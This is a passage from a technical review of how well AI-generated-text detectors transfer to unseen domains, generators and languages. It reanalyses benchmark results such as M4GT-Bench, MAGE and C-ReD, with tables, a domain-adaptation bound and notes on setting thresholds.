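| Creative writing | 78.6 | 72.7 | **99.7** | 94.2 | 81.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.1 | **99.5** | 84.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on informal writing transfer better. Part of the advantage seems to come from the two informal domains resembling each other, since a detector trained on creative writing scores 94.2 on Yelp reviews. But some of it remains on formal writing. Detectors trained on either informal domain are better at detecting machine-written abstracts than one trained on news. On news, the detector trained on Yelp reviews does better than the one trained on abstracts, while the one trained on creative writing does slightly worse.

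Detectors trained on abstracts also transfer poorly when the text comes from newer generators. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) collected text from seven models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They removed bullet points, stock openings and other obvious artefacts, then trained a separate detector for each combination of model, prompt type and domain. Detectors trained on abstracts did worst, with accuracy as low as 57% on news. Those trained on product reviews or on questions and answers transferred better to news.

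Detectors trained on English abstracts have transferred poorly from 2023 to 2026, with exceptions such as M4's ChatGPT abstracts, but Chinese corpora don't support a general preference for training on informal writing. In *C-HAT-Bench*, news is the strongest training domain for both detectors compared. In *C-ReD*, question-and-answer text often transfers better than film reviews, which are highly stylised and opinionated.

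### New generators

Wang and colleagues also fixed the domain and varied the generator, once with arXiv abstracts and once with Wikipedia articles. The ranking of the encoders reversed in these tests. Averaged over all pairs of generators, RoBERTa scored 95.9% on arXiv and 99.4% on Wikipedia, while ELECTRA scored 72.5% and 76.6%.

A shortcut could account for part of RoBERTa's advantage. Any cue that marks the human texts still works on a new generator if that generator's output lacks it. The line breaks in M4's human abstracts are one such cue, which RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves and ELECTRA's discards. The same cue would be useless or harmful in another domain, which fits the result in the first table, where the arXiv-trained RoBERTa detector flags nearly everything that isn't an arXiv abstract. This is a conjecture, and the much better transfer of the ChatGPT version counts against it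 as a full explanation. Still, the possibility of such a shortcut makes good transfer between generators within one domain weaker evidence of a general detector than it appears.

BLOOMz was the outlier among M4's generators. ELECTRA trained on BLOOMz abstracts caught only 2.6% of ChatGPT's, 3.0% of davinci-003's and 9.0% of Cohere's. GPTZero, a commercial detector that Wang and colleagues used without retraining, caught between 0% and 7.6% of BLOOMz texts in the five domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that BLOOMz writes differently because its developers fine-tuned it mainly on data for standard language-processing tasks. On Wikipedia, however, RoBERTa trained on any of the other three generators caught at least 99% of BLOOMz texts, so they overstate the case in saying that every detector struggled with BLOOMz. On arXiv, RoBERTa trained on any of those three caught 55 to 65% of BLOOMz texts,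 while RoBERTa trained on BLOOMz caught at least 99% of the other generators' texts.

ChatGPT and Cohere appeared to be similar sources. With GLTR features on arXiv, a classifier trained on ChatGPT scored 96.9% on Cohere, and one trained on Cohere scored 96.8% on ChatGPT. Both scored only about 65% on davinci-003, even though OpenAI made both davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Transfer again depended on the encoder. On Wikipedia, ELECTRA scored 92.7% when trained on Cohere and tested on ChatGPT, but only 59.3% when trained on ChatGPT and tested on Cohere.

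Pu and colleagues tested more generators, 13 in all, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, including several sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and LLaMA. Each model continued the first 20 tokens of human news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia articles, producing passages of about 120 tokens. They trained an ELECTRA detector for each generator and type of text, and these detectors averaged 94 to 96% accuracy on text from the generator they were trained on. Their most consistent finding concerns models from the same family, for which the table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points. "Up" means training on the smaller or older model and testing on the larger or newer one, and "down" means the reverse.

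| Pair | News, up | News, down | Reviews, up | Reviews, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | −1.11 | 1.18 | −1.50 | 1.47 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | 0.04 | 2.16 | −2.31 | 3.41 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | −4.40 | 4.94 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) and GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.46 | 1.47 | 5.48 |

Detectors trained on text from the smaller model in a family transfer well to text from the larger one, but transfer is weaker in the other direction. Pu and colleagues conjecture that the smaller model makes similar mistakes to the larger one but a wider range of them, so a detector trained on the smaller model's text can also recognize the larger model's.

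There is a simpler possibility for some of these pairs. Let $h(D)$ be a detector's human recall and $m_N(D)$ its machine recall on generator $N$. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,

$$\text{Gap}_N^{D_M} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(D_N) - h(D_M)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[m_N(D_N) - m_N(D_M)\big].$$

Swapping $M$ and $N$ flips the sign of the first bracket, because both gaps use the same human texts. If the two detectors differ mainly in human recall, the two gaps will be nearly equal and opposite, as they are for LLaMA and for GPT-2. There, the smaller model's detector is better by about the same margin on both models' texts. It might have trained on more informative text, or its training run might just have gone better. Pu and colleagues tested for statistical significance by resampling the test texts, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The good transfer from small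 to large is therefore better supported than the asymmetry. That transfer also held when they replaced ELECTRA with another encoder, ALBERT.

No single detector covered all 13 generators. Detectors trained on the other models did especially poorly on GPT-3 and GPT-4. On at least some of the material, every detector except the one trained on GPT-4 fell more than 20 points short on GPT-3, and even combining data from the other eleven models didn't solve the problem. A plausible reason is that these were the only two models in the set that their developer had tuned to follow instructions, while the others just continue text.

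Almost every widely used generator now has such tuning, and detectors often transfer better between them. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports only slightly lower performance when the test generator differs from the training generator. Xia and colleagues found fairly stable transfer among their seven models, except that detectors trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama. Transfer to or from some generators is therefore still poor, sometimes in only one direction. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, RoBERTa trained on GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 62.9 on Claude-instant, but when trained on Claude-instant it reached 96.8 on GPT-3.5.

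### HC3, ELI5 and five unseen models

A benchmark from March 2026, *Detecting the Machine*, makes it possible to check these patterns with several encoders of similar size. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used HC3, which contains answers by people and ChatGPT, and a second corpus that pairs human answers from the Reddit forum ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, with answers from Mistral-7B. They matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length, then trained five encoders on each corpus for one pass through the data. The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points, at a threshold of 0.5.

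| Encoder | AUROC, HC3 to ELI5 | Gap on ELI5 | AUROC, ELI5 to HC3 | Gap on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.949 | 9.9 | 0.908 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.974 | 16.8 | 0.966 | 6.3 |
| ELECTRA | 0.960 | 11.1 | 0.932 | −1.5 |
| DistilBERT | 0.958 | 8.6 | 0.931 | 8.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.876 | 20.7 | 0.889 | 11.4 |

RoBERTa ranks texts best in both directions but has the second-largest gap on ELI5, mostly because of its threshold. It gives Mistral's answers an average score of 0.999, so nearly all its errors are human texts labeled as machine-written. Its accuracy of 79.7% therefore implies that it recognizes about 59% of human texts. The same calculation gives roughly 15% for DeBERTa-v3. Wang and colleagues had concluded from their M4 results that detectors tend to mistake machine text for human text on new sources. On ELI5, these detectors make the opposite error, so a developer can't assume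 that an unfamiliar source will lead to missed machine texts and few false accusations.

ELECTRA's negative gap on HC3 is weak evidence of good transfer, because the baseline, the ELECTRA detector trained on HC3, was easy to beat. That detector had an AUROC of 0.997 on HC3 but an accuracy of only 86.4%, again because its threshold was badly placed.

Baidya and colleagues describe the move between the two corpora as a change of domain, but 69% of the HC3 pairs also come from ELI5, so the domain changes only in part. The generator changes completely, but a new generator can't affect a fixed detector's recall on human text, so the false positives are puzzling. The human answers must differ between the corpora in some way, and differences in how the two collections were prepared seem at least as likely as differences in style.

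Baidya and colleagues then tested the HC3 detectors on 200 answers per corpus from each of five unseen models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. On ELI5 questions, it fell to 0.858 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. ELECTRA's AUROC on ELI5 stayed between 0.910 and 0.968, while DeBERTa-v3's ranged from 0.499 to 0.607. They conclude that a change of domain hurts detection more than a change of generator.

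Two other comparisons had similar results. Xia and colleagues found their largest losses between domains. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, RoBERTa's average F1 was 83.0 across domains and 91.8 across generators, including cases where the training and test sets matched. ELECTRA on M4 is a counterexample. The DeBERTa result is also poor evidence for the general claim, because that detector had reached 0.876 on ELI5 with Mistral's answers, so a change of domain alone can't explain why it dropped to chance with other generators. None of the five unseen models is a leading commercial system, so the test also doesn't show how these detectors would handle one.

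### Why some sources transfer better

Formal style is the most popular explanation for why detectors trained on abstracts transfer poorly, and it may contribute, but no single grammatical habit explains the losses. Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between human and machine text in the training data, subtracted the same difference in the test data, and correlated the result with accuracy. Passive voice had one of the strongest correlations with transfer between domains, about 0.29 for both encoders, and they suggest that frequent passives make abstracts poor training data. But a correlation of that size accounts for less than 9% of the variation in accuracy, and no feature remained significant for transfer between domains once they corrected for testing 80 features at once.

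The evidence is better for transfer between generators. Differences in the use of the past tense correlated with the accuracy of DeBERTa detectors at 0.42, and differences in the use of "it" correlated with the accuracy of XLM-R detectors at 0.39. Both correlations remained significant after the correction. They support the idea that detectors transfer between generators that write in similar ways, but they are moderate and don't show that the detectors use these features.

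Baidya and colleagues found that generators whose text was less similar to that of ChatGPT, the training generator, tended to be slightly easier to detect. They embedded text from ChatGPT and the five unseen models with DeBERTa-v3, then measured the distance between the sets of embeddings in three ways. On both corpora, all three distances correlated negatively with the loss in AUROC, from −0.30 to −0.44. AUROC fell most on the two Qwen models, which were closest to ChatGPT. If transfer depended only on habits shared with the training generator, the closer generators should have been easier to detect.

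Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and there are fewer independent data points than it seems, because the same five generators appear once for each encoder. The result still makes sense, because a model's text can differ from ChatGPT's by being even less like human writing, which doesn't make it harder to detect. A detector misses text that falls on the human side of the boundary it has learned, and distance from ChatGPT alone can't measure which side the text is on.

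The remaining possible explanation is the encoder's pretraining. Wang and colleagues attribute ELECTRA's good transfer between domains to its pretraining on spotting replaced words, which resembles the detection task. But they compared a large ELECTRA with a base-size RoBERTa, so size could also be responsible. Among the base-size encoders that Baidya and colleagues trained, ELECTRA had no clear lead when moving between HC3 and ELI5, although it held up well on the five unseen models' answers to ELI5 questions. DeBERTa-v3 has the same type of pretraining as ELECTRA and transferred worst of all, so this pretraining isn't enough by itself. It may still help, because DeBERTa-v3 needed different training settings and reached only 77.9% accuracy on ELI5 even when trained on it.

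*C-HAT-Bench* shows more directly that how useful a source is for training depends on the detector. GPT was the best training generator for one of its two detectors and the worst for the other, even with the best threshold chosen separately for every cell of the matrix. A developer deciding which generator to train on therefore has to compare generators using the detector they plan to train.

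## Choosing which generators to train on, and how many

In 2023, Pu and colleagues trained 13 detectors, each on text from a single generator, and none worked on all the other generators. Broad coverage therefore requires training on text from several. Each added generator raises the cost, and companies keep releasing new ones, so no training set stays complete. How many generators a developer needs depends on how well a detector trained on some of them works on the rest.

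### Why pooling can help

Suppose every text from one generator has a quirk that human writing almost never has, such as a one-line summary at the end. If that generator supplies all the machine text in the training data, a detector can bring its loss close to zero using the quirk alone. In a pool of five generators with equal shares, the same quirk identifies only 20% of the machine texts. A feature that all five share still identifies every machine text, so pooling makes shared features more useful to the detector than those specific to one generator.

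Pooling doesn't force the detector to use shared features, though. A large network can reach an equally low training loss by learning a separate quirk for each of the five generators, but it would then fail to recognise a sixth generator with a new quirk. A leave-one-out test, which trains the detector without one generator and then tests it on that generator, can reveal this problem.

Even the first network will catch a sixth generator that writes like one of the five, and a larger pool makes such a resemblance more likely. Let $Q_s$ be the distribution of texts from generator $s$, and let $r_s$ be the share of them that the detector misses. Take any weighted mixture of the training generators, with weights $v_s$ that sum to 1, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between that mixture and the new generator (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set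 of texts). Then

$$r_{\text{new}} \le \sum_s v_s r_s + \delta \le \max_s r_s + \delta.$$

Adding a generator to the pool can reduce the smallest achievable $\delta$ and never increases it. But it can increase the $r_s$, because one detector then has to fit more kinds of text.

### The generalisation bound

Kristanto and colleagues apply a more general version of this argument to detectors. It is a bound from research on domain adaptation, which studies classifiers trained on one kind of data (the source) and used on another (the target). The target error is at most the source error plus $\frac{1}{2}d$ plus $\lambda$, where $d$ depends on how different the two sets of texts are and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one classifier of that type could reach on both.

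Two classifiers of the same type as the detector may disagree at different rates on source texts and target texts. The quantity $d$ is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of such classifiers. Pooling usually increases the first term, because a varied training set is harder to fit, and is meant to reduce the second.

The bound on the error is usually too high to be useful for text detectors. If only the generator changes and half the texts are human, the source and target differ in only half their texts, so $\frac{1}{2}d$ is at most 0.5. At that maximum, with a training error of 1% and a $\lambda$ of 1%, the bound is 52%. A detector that missed every machine text would have an error of only about 50%.

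Real generators come close to this worst case. In M4GT-Bench, Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier to identify which of six generators, or a person, had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. If a classifier can tell generators apart that well, $d$ must be near its maximum. Yet detectors often catch nearly all the text from a generator they weren't trained on, so we can't use the bound to predict which generators' text a detector will miss or how many generators to collect.

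The third term, $\lambda$, is harder still to use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that measuring it usually takes some labelled target data, which a developer doesn't have for a generator that doesn't exist yet. When $\lambda$ is large, no single classifier does well on both source and target. This would happen if a new generator wrote so much like the people in the training data that a detector could catch it only by flagging their writing too. Adding more generators to the training pool wouldn't help in that case.

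Making the sources look alike to the detector is also not enough. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case from image recognition in which a network trained to hide the difference between two domains had a much higher $\lambda$, the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on both domains, than an ordinary pretrained network. In text detection, features that hide which generator wrote a text may also hide that a machine wrote it.

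### One pooled detector or a vote of specialists

A developer with data from 13 generators can train a separate detector for each and combine their votes, or train one detector on the pooled data. Pu and colleagues tried both with ELECTRA, then retrained the pooled detector without data from some of the generators. The table gives accuracy in percent on balanced test sets.

| Detector | News, average | News, GPT-4 | News, LLaMA 13B | Reviews, average | Reviews, GPT-4 | Reviews, LLaMA 13B |
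|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 13 specialists | 81.1 | 50.6 | 58.8 | 85.2 | 52.0 | 70.2 |
| Pooled, all 13 generators | 88.0 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Pooled, without four larger models | 88.2 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Pooled, without both LLaMA models | 91.6 | 93.2 | 80.8 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| Pooled, without GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 62.8 | 93.5 |

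The vote fails on GPT-4 because few of the specialists recognise its text. Even if the GPT-3 and GPT-4 specialists are both right, the other eleven can outvote them. Averaging the specialists' probabilities gave almost the same results as voting, and averaging their parameters did worse. The pooled detector was trained on text from all 13 generators, so its lead over the vote applies to known generators and may not hold for unseen ones.

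The pooled detector scored lower than the specialists did on text from their own generators, averaging 88.0% on news and 94.3% on reviews, against 94.1% and 96.2% for the specialists. But a user would have to know which generator to suspect in order to choose the right specialist.

The third row leaves out GPT-4, LLaMA 13B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-2 XL, each of which has a smaller or older relative in the pool. Accuracy on GPT-4 news dropped by 2.3 points, but the average hardly changed. Pu and colleagues, who paid about $450 for their GPT-4 texts, recommend this approach to developers on a small budget.

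Leaving out both LLaMA models made the detector worse on LLaMA but improved its average on news by 3.6 points. Training on LLaMA texts may have made the detector rely less on features that worked for the other generators. But the average on reviews fell slightly, and ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the gain on news.

Removing GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the training pool left eleven generators, none of them tuned to follow instructions. The detector's accuracy on a balanced test of GPT-4 news was then 42.7%, which is worse than chance. This means it flagged human articles more often than GPT-4 articles, by 14.6 percentage points. For these generators, then, including one model of each type mattered far more than including several sizes of the same model.

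### More families in the same number of texts

A pool with more generators usually also has more text, and either could improve a detector. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, kept the amount of text constant. They grouped 20 of MAGE's generators into seven families and reserved two, OPT and FLAN-T5, for testing. They trained detectors on two, three, four or all five of the remaining families, always with 12,000 texts in total, divided evenly among the families. The table gives accuracy in percent for a plain BERT classifier and for their own method, which tries to separate signs of machine authorship from signs of a particular generator.

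| Detector and unseen family | 2 families | 3 families | 4 families | 5 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, OPT | 72.8 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| BERT, FLAN-T5 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Their method, OPT | 73.1 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Their method, FLAN-T5 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

Of the three other training methods, two gained between 4 and 11 points from the wider pool, and the third, which relies on clustering, gained almost nothing. Still, four of the five methods improved on both unseen families without any extra text, which is good evidence that variety itself helps.

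Pu, Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that diversity, rather than volume, is the key driver of generalisation. This experiment can't show that volume matters less, because the volume never changed. They also trained BERT on the full data from six families, which is up to ten times as much text, and it reached 82.1% on OPT and 60.9% on FLAN-T5. The extra text and the sixth family together added only 4.0 and 2.8 points, so volume probably matters less than variety here, although a clean test would change one at a time.

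It's also unclear whether the gains come from variety in general or from one useful family. Five families allow ten pairs, and a detector trained on a pair that includes a close relative of OPT should do much better on OPT than one trained on a pair that doesn't. A larger pool is more likely to include such a relative. Training a detector on each of the ten pairs would show how much the choice matters, and a developer who can train on only two or three generators needs to know that more than the average effect of adding another.

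### When a whole family is missing

*MAGE* ran the broadest of the early leave-one-out tests, removing each of seven model families from training in turn and testing on the missing one. Its best detector used Longformer, an encoder that accepts longer texts than RoBERTa. Here are that detector's results with and without the tested family in training.

| Training data | Human recall | Machine recall | Average recall | AUROC |
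|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 82.8% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.99 |
| Tested family removed | 83.3% | 89.9% | 86.6% | 0.95 |

Human recall barely changes, as expected when only the generators differ, and the whole loss is in machine recall. FastText, a simpler classifier based on word statistics, lost twice as much, with machine recall falling from 71% to 54%. The pretrained encoder therefore seems to learn more of what the families have in common.

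However, the average over seven families hides large differences. In the leave-one-family-out test by Pu, Cheng and colleagues, BERT's accuracy was 96.7% on EleutherAI's models, 96.4% on BLOOM and 92.4% on GLM, but 78.6% on OpenAI's GPT models and 60.9% on FLAN-T5. The Longformer detector in MAGE also had the most difficulty with OpenAI's models and FLAN-T5. EleutherAI's models, BLOOM and several others in the pool simply continue a text, so removing one of them leaves plenty of similar text in the training data. The same detector would appear to generalise better on a benchmark with more models of this kind.

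### False alarms in M4GT-Bench

Wang and colleagues ran the same type of test on the English part of M4GT-Bench, with much worse results. RoBERTa's accuracy was 99.3% when they split the texts at random, with every generator in both the training and test sets, but fell to 79.4% on GPT-4 when GPT-4 was left out of training. They concluded that detectors generalise poorly to unseen generators. However, RoBERTa detected 100% of the GPT-4 texts, so all its errors were human texts that it flagged as machine-generated.

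On a balanced test set, accuracy is the average of the two recalls, which gives

$$\text{false positive rate} = 1 + \text{machine recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

For GPT-4, this is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.794$, or about 41%. The test sets were balanced, since only equal class shares reproduce the reported precision. The next table applies the formula to three of their detectors. It lists machine recall and then the false positive rate, both in percent. The GLTR column is the logistic regression on word ranks. The first row uses a machine share of 57%, inferred from the results for the random split.

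| Generator missing from training | RoBERTa | XLM-R | GLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 99.6 / 1 | 98.8 / 7 | 88.7 / 22 |
| davinci-003 | 98.5 / 40 | 90.5 / 22 | 78.1 / 18 |
| ChatGPT | 99.9 / 34 | 100.0 / 29 | 96.3 / 21 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 / 41 | 99.9 / 44 | 98.2 / 20 |
| Cohere | 98.5 / 42 | 98.0 / 26 | 99.3 / 20 |
| Dolly-v2 | 97.5 / 42 | 84.6 / 26 | 72.2 / 17 |
| BLOOMz | 60.2 / 40 | 72.2 / 26 | 50.5 / 16 |

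RoBERTa's false positive rate rises from about 1% to between 34% and 42%, whichever of the six generators is left out of training. Removing one generator shouldn't raise it this much, since removing a whole family of generators in MAGE left human recall almost unchanged. The likelier cause is that the human texts in these test sets differed from those in training.

The description of the experiment supports this. Each test set combined the missing generator's texts with "the upsampled human-written texts". Elsewhere in the paper, that phrase refers to the 50,997 separately cleaned human texts that Wang and colleagues added to balance the corpus. In the random split, the training and test data both contained original and added human texts. In the leave-one-out tests, the detectors seem to have been trained mainly on the original human texts, with the added ones appearing only in the test data.

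Line breaks could explain part of the problem, since the original human abstracts from arXiv contain them and the added ones reportedly don't. A RoBERTa detector that had learned to treat text without line breaks as machine-written would flag the added abstracts. These make up about a quarter of the added texts, so this alone would produce a false positive rate of about 25%.

The other two detectors help test this explanation. XLM-R's tokenizer discards line breaks, and its false positive rate rises less than RoBERTa's for all six generators, though only slightly less for GPT-4. It still rises a lot, so line breaks can't be the only difference. The GLTR classifier, which uses only word ranks, flags slightly fewer human texts than in the random split. By that measure, the added texts are worded no more like machine text than other human texts are. This suggests that the fine-tuned encoders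 had learned something peculiar to the original human texts.

The GLTR results also count against another explanation, that moving human texts into the test set left too high a share of machine texts in the training data. That imbalance would make any detector more likely to flag text as machine-written, so the GLTR classifier should have produced more false alarms too, but it did not.

Most of the drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from the change in human texts. RoBERTa detected at least 97% of the text from five of the six unseen generators, above the average in MAGE. These results give little reason to worry about unseen generators of that kind, but they show how badly a detector can perform on human writing that was collected in a different way.

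The detectors clearly failed to recognise only one generator missing from their training data, BLOOMz, on which all three had machine recall between 50% and 72%. Its text isn't especially human-like, and a detector trained on it can recognise it easily. When Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to name the generator, even the weakest identified BLOOMz with an F1 above 90%. FLAN-T5 may be a similar case, since its developers, like those of BLOOMz, tuned it on a large collection of standard language-processing tasks.

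### Newer generators

By 2025, almost every widely used generator had been tuned to follow instructions, so a pool from that period has fewer gaps like the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. *C-ReD*, the Chinese benchmark, fine-tuned detectors on seven generators, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and kept two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for testing. The table gives the AUROC of RoBERTa-base, the smallest of these detectors.

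| Domain | Average of the seven training generators | Claude 3.5 Haiku (unseen) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| School compositions | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.857 |
| Questions and answers | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.949 |
| News | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Academic writing | 0.937 | 0.972 | 0.908 |

RoBERTa did not train on Claude or Gemini, yet in three of the five domains it separated Claude's text from human text better than that of any generator it had trained on. Gemini's text was harder to detect, with the lowest AUROC of all nine generators in three domains. Averaged over the five domains, the AUROC is 0.984 for Claude, 0.932 for Gemini and 0.963 for the seven training generators. For this detector, the small remaining gap that *C-ReD* reports between seen and unseen generators therefore exists only for Gemini. How far a generator's writing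 is from human writing can evidently matter more than whether the detector has trained on that generator.

Before fine-tuning, the same RoBERTa detector had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.74 on the two unseen generators. It had been trained on text from GPT-2, so the improvement from fine-tuning combines the benefits of newer generators, Chinese text and matching domains. *C-ReD* doesn't test a smaller pool of generators, so its results don't show whether all seven were necessary.

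Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, used a much larger pool of 38 generators writing in English and Russian. They removed one model family at a time (DeepSeek, Mistral or Llama) from the training data and tested a multilingual encoder, mmBERT, on a model from that family. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, removing the family changed recall on machine text from 94.1% to 94.7% for DeepSeek, from 85.9% to 84.6% for Mistral and from 93.4% to 93.2% for Llama. They conclude that the variety of their data lets a detector learn universal signs of AI writing.

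The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence than the Mistral and Llama results, because the test model was a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had retrained on its own model's output, and other Qwen models stayed in the training data. Tolstykh and colleagues also didn't train a detector on a narrower pool for comparison, and detectors can sometimes work well when trained on very few generators. In *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a detector trained only on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA caught all of Claude's texts and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones. In the tests by Baidya and colleagues, a RoBERTa detector trained only on ChatGPT recognised five unseen models on familiar questions.

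Perfect recall on an unseen generator is somewhat suspect. The human texts in the *DeBERTa-Sentinel* test came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A detector that had learned to recognise those pages and flag everything else would also catch all of Claude's texts. Keeping the human texts from the same collection is the right way to isolate the effect of a new generator, but it does not rule out this shortcut.

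Some recent generators remain hard to detect. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two feature-based classifiers, trained on different corpora, on generators that neither corpus contained. One missed 23.3% of GPT-5.2's texts and 0.8% of DeepSeek V3.2's, while the other missed about 3.5% of each. An unseen generator can therefore be hard for a detector trained on one corpus and easy for a detector trained on another. The test had no human texts, so the classifier that missed fewer GPT-5.2 texts may simply label more texts as AI-written, whatever their source.

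Adding the difficult generator to the pool doesn't always solve the problem. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) describes a detector based on how much transitions between sentences vary. Its accuracy on unseen generators was 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but 68.9% for GPT-5. Since it wrongly flags only 0.7% of human texts, it must miss most of GPT-5's output if the test set was balanced. Training on GPT-5 text narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If GPT-5 varies its transitions much as people do, no amount of training text will close the gap for a detector that relies mainly on this feature. In the bound, $\lambda$ is large for such detectors, and the remedy is a detector that can use other features.

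### Picking the pool

No experiment so far supports a fixed number of generators. Training on two was enough in one case, while training on eleven was useless for detecting GPT-4 in another. A better approach is to start with one current model from each major company or family, then run a leave-one-out test on that pool. If machine recall on a family stays high when it is left out of training, including it adds little, and its share of the budget can go elsewhere. A family with low recall in this test, like BLOOMz or FLAN-T5, has no substitute in the pool and should stay if people are likely to use it.

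This only works if every test uses the same held-out human texts, prepared in the same way as the human texts in training. The developer should also look at recall on human text and recall on machine text separately. In M4GT-Bench, RoBERTa's accuracy on the GPT-4 test is low because it mislabels human text, and it already detects GPT-4 text well. A developer who looked only at accuracy might waste money on more GPT-4 text.

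## Choosing domains and languages, and setting the threshold

Adding a domain to a training corpus takes more work than adding a generator, because it requires new human texts as well as machine texts. A detector trained without a domain can wrongly flag human texts from that domain, even while it still catches nearly all the machine texts. A new generator doesn't change a fixed detector's false positive rate, because it adds no human texts.

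The machine texts also change with the domain. In M4GT-Bench, Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier to identify a text's generator. Its accuracy fell from 97% to between 37% (arXiv abstracts) and 78% (student essays) when the training data didn't include the tested domain. Much of what identifies a generator therefore seems to be specific to the kind of writing. Distinguishing human from machine text is easier, and detectors often lose much less accuracy on that task when the domain is new.

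### MAGE's unseen-domain test

MAGE treats each of its ten human datasets as a domain. In the leave-one-out test, ten detectors were each trained on nine domains, with text from all the generators, and tested on the remaining one. The table compares the average results with those of detectors trained on all ten domains. GLTR is the classifier based on word ranks.

| Detector | Training data | Human recall | Machine recall | AUROC |
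|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | All domains | 82.8% | 98.3% | 0.99 |
| Longformer | Tested domain removed | 38.1% | 98.8% | 0.93 |
| FastText | All domains | 86.3% | 71.3% | 0.83 |
| FastText | Tested domain removed | 54.3% | 72.8% | 0.72 |
| GLTR | All domains | 12.4% | 98.4% | 0.74 |
| GLTR | Tested domain removed | 15.8% | 97.1% | 0.72 |

On an unseen domain, Longformer flags 62% of human texts as machine-written, compared with 17% when a whole family of generators is left out of training instead. It still misses almost no machine text on the unseen domain, so a developer who looked only at machine recall would think the detector had transferred perfectly. Training on nine domains evidently did not teach the detector what human writing looks like in a tenth.

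The AUROC is much less alarming, because a machine text from the unseen domain still scores higher than a human one 93% of the time. But human texts from the new domain score higher than the human texts in training did, and many now lie above the threshold. GLTR's human recall looks similar, but it was just as low when every domain was in the training data, and with an AUROC of 0.72 no threshold would make it a good detector.

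*MAGE* offers an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, and the human texts that Longformer wrongly flagged had perplexity about as low as the machine texts it caught. The three domains it misjudged most often also have low average perplexity: the short stories of ROCStories, the BBC news of XSum and the technology news of TLDR. So the detector may have learned to treat predictable text as machine text, which is sensible within one domain but wrongly flags people who write in a plain or formulaic genre. This is only a correlation, and other differences between the datasets could explain the errors.

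### Moving the threshold

If a detector's ranking of texts is mostly intact, moving the threshold should recover much of the loss. *MAGE* set a threshold for each of the ten detectors using 0.1% of the in-domain data, which was four texts for one Reddit domain. It then averaged the ten thresholds and used that average for every domain.

| Test | Human recall, before and after | Machine recall, before and after |
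|---|---|---|
| Unseen domains | 38.1% → 82.9% | 98.8% → 80.5% |
| Unseen generators | 83.3% → 86.1% | 89.9% → 89.2% |
| Four new datasets, with text from GPT-4 | 52.5% → 88.8% | 99.1% → 84.1% |

On unseen domains, the average of the two recalls rose from 68.4% to 81.8%. On unseen generators it rose by only one point, because the threshold was already about right.

Because the final threshold was an average in which each domain counted for only a tenth, the correction was mostly a general one that raised the threshold for every unfamiliar kind of writing. The last row, which covers news, dialogue, biomedical answers and film reviews from datasets outside the training corpus, supports this. If the same averaged threshold was used there, as seems likely, the improvement required no labelled texts from those datasets.

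However, raising the threshold reduced machine recall from 82% to 37% on GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the texts in those four datasets. The test counts paraphrased human texts as machine-generated, so these figures don't measure only the detection of disguised machine text. At the new threshold, the detector still flagged 17% of human texts from unseen domains.

To do better than a general correction, a user has to know which domain a text comes from and have texts from that domain whose authorship is certain. Four are far too few to guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose someone places the threshold just above the highest score among $n$ human texts. A further human text from the same source is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all $n+1$, so it exceeds the threshold with probability

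$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

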